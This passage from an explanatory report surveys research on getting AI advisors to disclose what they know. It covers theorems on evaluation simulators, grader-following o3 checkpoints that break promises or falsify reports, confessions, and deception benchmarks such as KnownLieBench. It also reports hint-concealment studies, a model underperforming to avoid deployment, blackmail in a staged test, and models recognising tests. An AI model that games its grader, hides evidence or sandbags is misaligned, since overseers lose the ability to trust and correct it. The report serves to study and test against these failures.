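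An answer is *honest* if it is the one the advisor considers most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for an advisor that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding truthful answers then also rewards honest ones, but this becomes difficult when the evaluator can be wrong.

An *evaluation simulator* is an advisor that gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Suppose an advisor reads factories' maintenance logs and reports whether each factory is sound. The advisor earns a reward of 1 if an inspector agrees with its report and 0 otherwise. The inspector can't detect hidden faults, but the logs reveal them.

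| Factory | Inspector's verdict | Honest advisor's report | Evaluation simulator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| Visible fault | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| Hidden fault | Sound | Unsound | Sound |

If 5% of the factories in training have hidden faults, the simulator earns 1 every time and the honest advisor averages 0.95. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes the advisor can learn to predict, every advisor that maximises the reward is an evaluation simulator. Occasional random slips don't have this effect, because the advisor can't tell when the inspector will tick the wrong box, so its best guess at the verdict is still the truth.

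Now suppose that no factory in training has a hidden fault. The inspector's feedback is then perfect, but Friedl and colleagues prove that training may still produce a simulator. The proof has five steps:

1. Consider two goals, "give the answer most likely to be true" and "match the evaluator's verdict".
2. The evaluator is right throughout training, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. An advisor that skilfully pursues "match the evaluator's verdict" everywhere therefore earns the full reward in training.
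4. By assumption, the training method might produce any advisor that earns the full reward, so it might produce this one.
5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and this advisor repeats the error.

If training only eliminates advisors that lose reward, adding cases in which an honest advisor and a simulator give the same answers doesn't change how likely one is relative to the other. An honest advisor that was nine times as likely as a simulator at the start is still nine times as likely after a million such cases.

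The argument depends most on its fourth step. Friedl and colleagues call a training method *indifferent* if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of the advisors that perform perfectly in training. Real training might instead favour honesty, if the starting model already tends to be honest, or simulation, because language models begin by learning to predict what people write. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either result is.

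Friedl and colleagues also assume that the advisor and the developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question has one clear meaning. Their theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that an answer have no effect on the world apart from its reward, which may not hold for a forecast that changes a decision. The theorem about perfect feedback doesn't need that condition.

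### What this means for payment rules

Every payment rule covered so far calculates its reward from reports, outcomes or other people's reactions. These are all feedback on behaviour, so if developers use any of the rules as a training reward, the theorem applies wherever the feedback could be wrong. But the rules differ in what an advisor might learn instead of honest disclosure.

| Training reward | Habit the designer wants | Habit that can score as well | Where the two differ |
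|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation mechanism | Give the true rationale | Give a rationale the overseer will believe | Claims the overseer can't check |
| Peer prediction | Report what the inspection showed | Report what helps to predict other advisors' reports | Facts no other advisor has |
| Evidence market | Submit all the evidence | Submit whatever moves the judge | Evidence the judge misreads |
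| Second-opinion rule | Disclose what matters to the decision | Disclose what a copy would expose | Cases where no copy checks |

Scoring forecasts against real outcomes works better, because an advisor can't raise its score by misleading the overseer. An advisor trained this way on thousands of past shipments has good reason to forecast honestly on similar ones. But this scoring doesn't check the advisor's rationale, and an advisor that forecasts shipments honestly may still tell the overseer what the overseer expects to hear about questions nobody will ever settle.

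The theorem rules out certainty, but training could still succeed most of the time. Developers can make success more likely by adding cases in which a rival habit would lose reward. For example, the manufacturer could plant hidden faults in a factory it owns and reward the advisor for reporting them. An advisor that simulates an ordinary inspector would then do worse than an honest one, but one that recognises planted faults and reports only those would still earn the full reward.

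Friedl and colleagues suggest basing rewards on methods that interpret a system's internal workings, as well as on its behaviour. If such a method can distinguish an honest advisor from a simulator that gives the same answers, training no longer rewards them equally and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Models that follow their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a skilled reward-seeker looks the same as a model that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with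 those intentions.

Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers describing a grader that prefers one coding style and company leaders who prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so neither copy could imitate behaviour it had read about. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested.

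The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leaders. It identified the right target in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. As a control, they also measured preferences between users, company leaders and European Union law, which changed much less.

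In another test, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
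| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved better than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and much worse when it believed the opposite. An overseer who tested the model only where honesty was clearly rewarded would have concluded that training had made it more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

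Højmark and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Rewarding advisors for fooling a judge may therefore do harm beyond the individual errors, because it could teach them to follow the judge more generally.

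These results are about coding style and broken promises, and none of the models were trained with a reward for disclosing evidence. The o3 versions also lacked safety training, so the figures don't describe the released model. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that some unnoticed feature of the invented documents could have favoured the grader.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

Developers can also ask for a second report that earns its own reward. OpenAI announced one such method, called confessions, in December 2025. After answering, the model lists what a good answer required, where its own answer fell short, and any uncertainties. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and that admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. Under a similar rule, an advisor could admit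 that its forecast rests on a single month-old record without losing any of its reward for the forecast.

A model might also try to deceive the judge of its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose a model facing a hard programming task has a 10% chance of honestly writing code that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge can confirm that admission more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than a lie.

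Barak and colleagues describe a test of this argument in which a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to print the required number after each sentence even when the sentence had a different number of words. As training went on, the judge of the answers became worse at catching these failures, while the confessions became more accurate, approaching 100%.

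Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training, using situations that differed from those in training. After the training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to admit failing a specific requirement, whereas before it had often only expressed uncertainty. Results got worse on one test, in which the model believed that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. They consider these cases borderline, but for an overseer the missing reason might be the most important evidence.

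The argument that honesty is easier depends on how often the judge would accept a denial. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of true admissions. If it would accept only 50% of denials, as it might with crude cheating, the advisor earns more by admitting what it did. But if the advisor has hidden a document the judge has never heard of, the judge might accept 99% of claims that nothing is missing, and the advisor then earns slightly more by denying it. An admission gives the judge one thing to check, whereas a claim of completeness may be as hard to check as the original report. A log of the documents the advisor opened would make such denials riskier.

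Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: a model might confess honestly about everything it was asked but leave out what nobody thought to ask. OpenAI reports that when confessions fail, it is usually because the model is confused rather than trying to mislead. Since the judge doesn't need an answer key, developers can add confessions to all of a model's reward-based training. That may make honest confession a broader habit than training on a few special cases would.

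### A reviewer that knows what the advisor knows

An outside judge may not know enough to notice an omission. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a reviewer as a small set of extra weights added to the model under review. The operator switches these weights on only after the model has answered, and the reviewer can then draw on the model's knowledge and its internal processing of the conversation. Because the extra weights are off in ordinary use, training them can't make the model's own answers worse.

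They tested it on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that others had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations.

| Reviewer | Affected answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the add-on | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the add-on | 96.6% | 95.3% |

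The ordinary Llama model had no training as a reviewer, so shared knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But the add-on often described the invented quirk behind an answer, which an outsider couldn't have known, even though its training data contained no examples of those quirks. Another version, trained without examples related to exploiting rewards, flagged 96.3% of affected answers. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four prompts.

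The theorem still applies to this method. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews that the add-on learned from, so a reviewer that reports only what Claude would accept could also have done well in training. But the result shows that honest reporting can extend to facts the trainers never saw. Dietz and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes went on to admit hidden objectives.

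### Training on a reader's accuracy

Two projects from 2026 train models directly on how much they help a reader, as Band and colleagues did in 2024 with a language model as the reader. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick out facts from a text that would improve on an existing recommendation. The reward is based on how much the facts improve the best decision someone could make using the recommendation. A fact gets no reward if the text doesn't support it or the recommendation already reflects it. The model is also rewarded for reporting nothing when there is nothing useful to add.

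They then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw the conversation and one group's verdict on it, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of a larger and more varied group. People were right 49.8% of the time without further help, 60.9% with the facts the model picked out, and only 48.2% with a prediction from a model trained to give the answer directly. Yet the predictions contained more information, and an ideal reader would have adopted them. Human overseers may therefore need evidence even when a forecast alone should be enough.

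The reward leaves out unusual evidence. Before training, a language model lists the facts that can count toward it, and the researchers drop those that appear too rarely for their value to be measured. An advisor trained this way gets no reward for revealing a decisive fact that appears in only one case. When Guo and colleagues showed medical examples to two doctors, one noticed that the system had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

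Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who read short posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. Each post came with a list of features to look for. They used these decisions to build a model that predicts how readers respond, then trained Qwen 3.6, an open language model, to write lists that maximise the log of the predicted probability that a reader decides correctly.

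In a new experiment with 1,277 people, readers were right 63.8% of the time with these lists, compared with 50.2% with no list. The best alternative method, which used the same training but replaced the volunteers' decisions with those of a language model simulating a human reader, reached 55.2%. The simulated reader had been right 76.4% of the time with the original lists, while real readers were right 51.3%. An overseer who trains an advisor on a simulated reader should therefore check the results with real ones.

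This reward also does not reliably encourage complete evidence. The lists couldn't state a verdict, but after training, 81.4% of the lists for AI-written posts pointed to signs of AI writing, compared with less than 40% under the other methods. A list of clues that all point the same way still conveys a verdict. If the model is confident of the answer, it gets a higher reward for showing only the evidence for that answer than for showing everything it noticed. Readers of such a list decide more accurately on average, but have little chance of noticing when the model is wrong. Readers in both studies could also see the text in question, so neither study tested whether a model would reveal a private document.

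### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Developers could instead try to prevent an advisor's effect on readers from influencing its training at all. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe such a design, from the research organisation LawZero, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They attribute the danger of dishonest AI to goals that systems pick up unintentionally, by imitating people and by earning rewards for how their outputs affect evaluators. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that gives the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

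Bengio and colleagues want the training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it corrects inconsistencies in the predictor's beliefs but never uses what happened after people acted on its answers. Suppose the manufacturer switches shipping companies because of a pessimistic forecast and is pleased with the result. A system rewarded for customer satisfaction might learn to be pessimistic, but this predictor would learn nothing from the manufacturer's reaction. They call it *disinterested* because it should have no preference about what its predictions bring about. Any work that requires pursuing a goal happens in separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor screens what that code does.

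The design conflicts with many of the payment rules in earlier sections, which reward reports for changing what an overseer believes or decides. A disinterested predictor would have no motive to hide, delay or volunteer evidence. The overseer would have to ask, for example, how likely it is that a crane at the port is broken, and what the forecast would be if it were. Ordinary software could ask thousands of such questions and list the answers that would change the forecast most, but it could find only the facts its questions covered.

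Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to Scientist AI. (Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.) Without a stake in the outcome, a predictor has no motive to deceive, but it could still mistake what people would say is true for what is true. If everyone who wrote about the port believed the crane was working, a predictor that had learned to model human statements would confidently report that it was, even if other data it had read implied otherwise. The case for the design therefore depends on whether training leads the predictor to the right probabilities on questions people can't check.

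Developers would also have to avoid choosing between versions of the predictor based on the consequences of their answers. A company that tried several versions and kept the one its customers liked best would be selecting for pleasing answers, even if each version's training had ignored those consequences.

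## Testing whether an AI advisor has disclosed what it knew

Training can teach an advisor to disclose only what someone would catch it hiding, so a designer has to test for disclosure directly. A tester can't normally see what a report leaves out, but can give the advisor facts that the overseer lacks and then check whether the report includes them.

### How to run a planted-evidence test

1. Choose questions with known answers, such as past shipments, and prepare a few facts that bear on each. Find out how much each fact is worth by asking the overseer for a forecast with and without it.
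2. Give the advisor the facts, mixed in with ordinary documents.
3. Check separately, with no reward at stake, that the advisor can find and state each fact.
4. Run the same questions under three rewards, so that disclosure raises the advisor's reward, has no effect on it, or lowers it. Keep everything else the same.
5. Record the share of planted facts that the advisor disclosed, the share of its factual claims that it invented, and how much the report improved the overseer's log score compared with the forecast alone.
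6. Repeat some runs with nothing planted.

The last step shows how often the grader raises false alarms. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) used 1,520 such runs to measure this for its detector. The grader can also miss omissions. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests for this by deleting important findings from research agents' records and checking whether the grading model detects the deletions.

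The tester also needs a rule for what counts as a failure to disclose. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts an omission as deceptive only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was important, and leaving it out would give the user a false picture. *Value Leakage* (2026) grades forecasts by models with a conflict of interest, and distinguishes mentioning the conflict from admitting that it skewed the forecast. Similarly, an advisor can list a document without revealing that its whole forecast depends on it.

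A test should measure disclosure separately from the overseer's gain because one can rise without the other. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model got human groups to share more information, but the groups' final decisions didn't improve.

If each question contains one planted fact, a tester needs about 200 questions under each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the disclosure rate from 90% to 80%.

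### How accurate forecasts can hide falling disclosure

Suppose a test covers 100 past shipments, all with good port records. The advisor gives each a 0.8 chance of arriving on time, and 80 do. Each record also names the ship's berth. The manufacturer knows that one berth was closed, but the advisor doesn't, and the 20 late shipments were all bound for that berth. If the manufacturer learns a shipment's berth, it can move its forecast to 0.01 for the closed berth and 0.99 for any other.

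The results in the table are hypothetical. A "false berth" means the advisor named an open berth for a ship bound for the closed one. The berths it disclosed are otherwise a representative sample.

| Effect of disclosure on reward | Advisor's average log score | Berths disclosed | False berths | Overseer's average gain over the forecast alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | −0.50 | 90 | 0 | +0.44 |
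| None | −0.50 | 20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Lowers it | −0.50 | 5 | 5 | −0.13 |

An accuracy test would give the advisor the same score every time, but the manufacturer loses most of the report's benefit when the advisor is no longer rewarded for disclosure. In the last row, the manufacturer would have done better to read only the forecast, because its losses from five false berths exceeded its gains from five true ones.

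### Giving models a reason to hide a known fact

No published study appears to follow all of these steps with any of the payment rules described earlier. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) comes closest. In its test, KnownLieBench, eighteen models played customer-service agents in cases where the customer was owed something, such as a refund to a bank card. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and scored only the cases where it answered correctly. They then gave the model a private business goal that favoured denying the claim, without telling it to lie.

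GPT-5.5 never made a false claim under this incentive, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made false claims in more than half of the cases, although it had answered 98.6% of the neutral questions correctly. Without the incentive, no model with reported figures made false claims more than 2.1% of the time. An accuracy test would therefore have missed the problem here too.

KnownLieBench counts false statements, so an agent that kept quiet about the refund did not count as lying. The count therefore probably understates how much the models concealed. In 67% of the conversations that contained a lie, the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed.

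The researchers also trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on conversations that ended with customers getting what they were owed. This cut its rate of false claims under the incentive from 51% to 40%. Training on conversations that ended the way the company wanted didn't clearly raise the rate.

*DecepEval* (2026) supports the paired design with a larger set of tasks. It compares neutral versions of 1,532 cases with versions that add pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions increased deception across nine leading models, including some that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

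The wording of an advisor's instructions can affect disclosure as much as the reward does. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents built on seven open models each had a private preference that they could reveal to the others. The share of agents that revealed it fell from 71% with no confidentiality instruction to 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strict one. A tester who changes the wording and the reward together won't know which one reduced disclosure.

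### Hint experiments

Another group of experiments measures how often models disclose that they used a planted hint. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. It is then given the question again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

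The best-known of these studies is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. Richard Young summarises its results in *Lie to Me* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is a warning for designers, because the training taught the models to use a source but not to disclose it.

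Richard Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in an average of 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had given the same answer before (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one that came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%).

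These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same responses raised the overall average to 82.6%. A tester can therefore compare rewards within one experiment, but can't conclude much from a single rate.

The result also depends on whether the tester reads the models' reasoning or only their final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Richard Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but many may have left it out because the prompt asked them only to select an answer, not to explain it. In either case, an overseer who sees only the final answer would usually not learn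 about the hint.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) gives an example closer to business advice. In one trial, a model's reasoning included a calculation that cancelling a research programme would lift profits past the target for the chief executive's bonus. The model left that calculation out of the rationale it delivered, for reasons a single trial can't establish.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into three models' reasoning telling them to leave an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from a list of great scientists. They then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was plausible, the models disclosed it 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of the time. When it was extreme, such as hatred of humans, they disclosed it between 1.0% and 17.9% of the time.

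The models often invented reasons instead, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists. A test that recorded only omissions would miss these inventions. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, however, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question in every run, even though the model had kept the item in 26% to 44% of its lists.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without misrepresenting the model's reasoning. They sampled many explanations from small models. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%. Extra samples raised this chance much less for other models and other kinds of hint.

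The objection is a good one, but the 90% figure doesn't show that any single explanation is likely to mention the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of its explanations would mention it at least once in 16 tries 89% of the time, yet an overseer who gets one report would usually not see it. An advisor may omit a fact because it can't report it or because the prompt or reward failed to bring it out. A tester can separate these causes by asking again, or by asking for a separately rewarded confession. If the missing fact then appears, the original prompt or reward was at fault.

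### Groups that must pool their facts

Models also leave out important facts when they have nothing to gain from omitting them. Psychologists study this in people with *hidden-profile* tasks. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose where to send evacuees. The shared facts make two towns look attractive, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a third site, on a hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know that a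 supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts point to the hill, which still has a driveway. The facts about the river and the dam are complements, like the two private coins, because each means little without the other.

Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. To find out whether the groups were failing to share facts or to use them, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent state every fact it had in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, which shows that the agents could use the facts but had not shared them.

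Asking agents to share everything was less effective than forcing them to. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, asking raised accuracy only to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for an agent that started with all the facts. A short routine worked better. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the favourite option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence before voting. Three models reached 73% to 80% accuracy this way on the 18 tasks. An overseer should try such a routine before rewarding disclosure, and a tester should compare any reward rule with it.

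Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, recorded each agent's private answer, its public answer and the clue it shared. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. The older GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but was worse at using it. The agents' accuracy as a team was roughly the rate at which they shared enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which they then used it correctly, so a tester needs to measure both.

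Mansuri and colleagues also estimate how much silence a group can tolerate. Let *a* be how often an agent that publicly goes along with the majority also changes its private answer. Let *γ* be the net rate at which visible disagreement corrects mistakes. In their model, a small correct minority can win over the group only if dissenters stay silent less often than

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the limit is 55%. The formula accounts for answers but not evidence, and it underestimates how often real teams recover when hidden clues are revealed.

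All these agents were working towards the same goal, so their silence wasn't strategic. If an advisor omits 40% of planted facts when disclosure lowers its reward, a tester therefore can't attribute all the omissions to the reward. The advisor might have omitted 30% anyway, so the test also needs a version in which disclosure doesn't affect the reward.

### What planted tests can miss

A test with planted evidence covers only what the tester knew about, so an advisor may report every planted document and still leave out something it worked out for itself. Reviewers can look for such omissions in the advisor's raw records. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers examined the model calls and all the code behind two papers written by AI agents. They found no sign of hidden results, but they did find five cases in which subordinate agents had made up or misrepresented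 results. The coordinating agent had caught all five. Two papers are too few to give a general rate, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that no study has measured how many of research agents' misleading reports involve invention and how many involve selective reporting.

Models may also recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't measure whether they consider whether they are being tested while working. Searching their reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they notice, since a model may notice without writing it down.

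An AI advisor can behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail. When researchers switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did. Other studies found weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models about oversight lowered the average rate at which they distorted information only from 32.4% to 25.4%, and most of the individual decreases varied between repeats. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by planting facts in the advisor's ordinary work.

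Finally, an advisor may use evidence without being able to report it. Anthropic found that Claude can describe a small set of its internal patterns much better than the rest. Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. In an experiment reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers trained models to give random weights to different features of a choice. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the true ones, rising to about 0.75 after training on accurate self-reports. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them, and removing models' reasons to hide things doesn't fix this.

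Rewards can't get an advisor to disclose what it is unable to report. The separate check in step 3 shows that the advisor can state a fact, but not that it knows how much the fact influenced its forecast. The tester can measure that influence by removing the document and asking the question again. If the forecast drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the document influenced it, even if the advisor says otherwise.

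### Results that would count against a mechanism

A mechanism fails the basic test if the advisor discloses no more planted facts under it than under an ordinary reward for accuracy. It also fails if the advisor discloses more but the overseer's log score doesn't improve, since the advisor may be padding its report, or if the advisor invents enough additional facts to cancel the gain. An average can hide selective disclosure, so the tester should plant facts both for and against the advisor's forecast and report the disclosure rate for each group separately.

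Each mechanism also makes a more specific prediction that a tester can check.

| Mechanism | What to plant | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation mechanism | A document that moves the forecast enough for the pay to cover a rationale | The advisor gives only a forecast, or credits an invented source |
| Evidence market | A document that the judge scores as useful, for an advisor who trades once | The advisor trades on the document but doesn't submit it |
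| Peer prediction | A detail that helps to predict another advisor's report | Leaving the detail out doesn't lower the advisor's score |
| Second-opinion rule | A fact that both systems know and that would change the decision | The first system leaves it out |

An advisor can omit a fact that no other advisor knows without contradicting the theory behind the last two mechanisms. A tester should still plant such facts, because an overseer needs to know how often the advisor volunteers them.

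If the mechanism is a training reward, the tester should repeat the test once training is over, with the reward or second opinion removed and with kinds of documents that never appeared in training. A sharp fall in disclosure would mean that the advisor had learned to satisfy the check. Steady disclosure would be good evidence that the mechanism works on similar documents, but the impossibility theorem for training rewards still applies to questions whose answers nobody can check.
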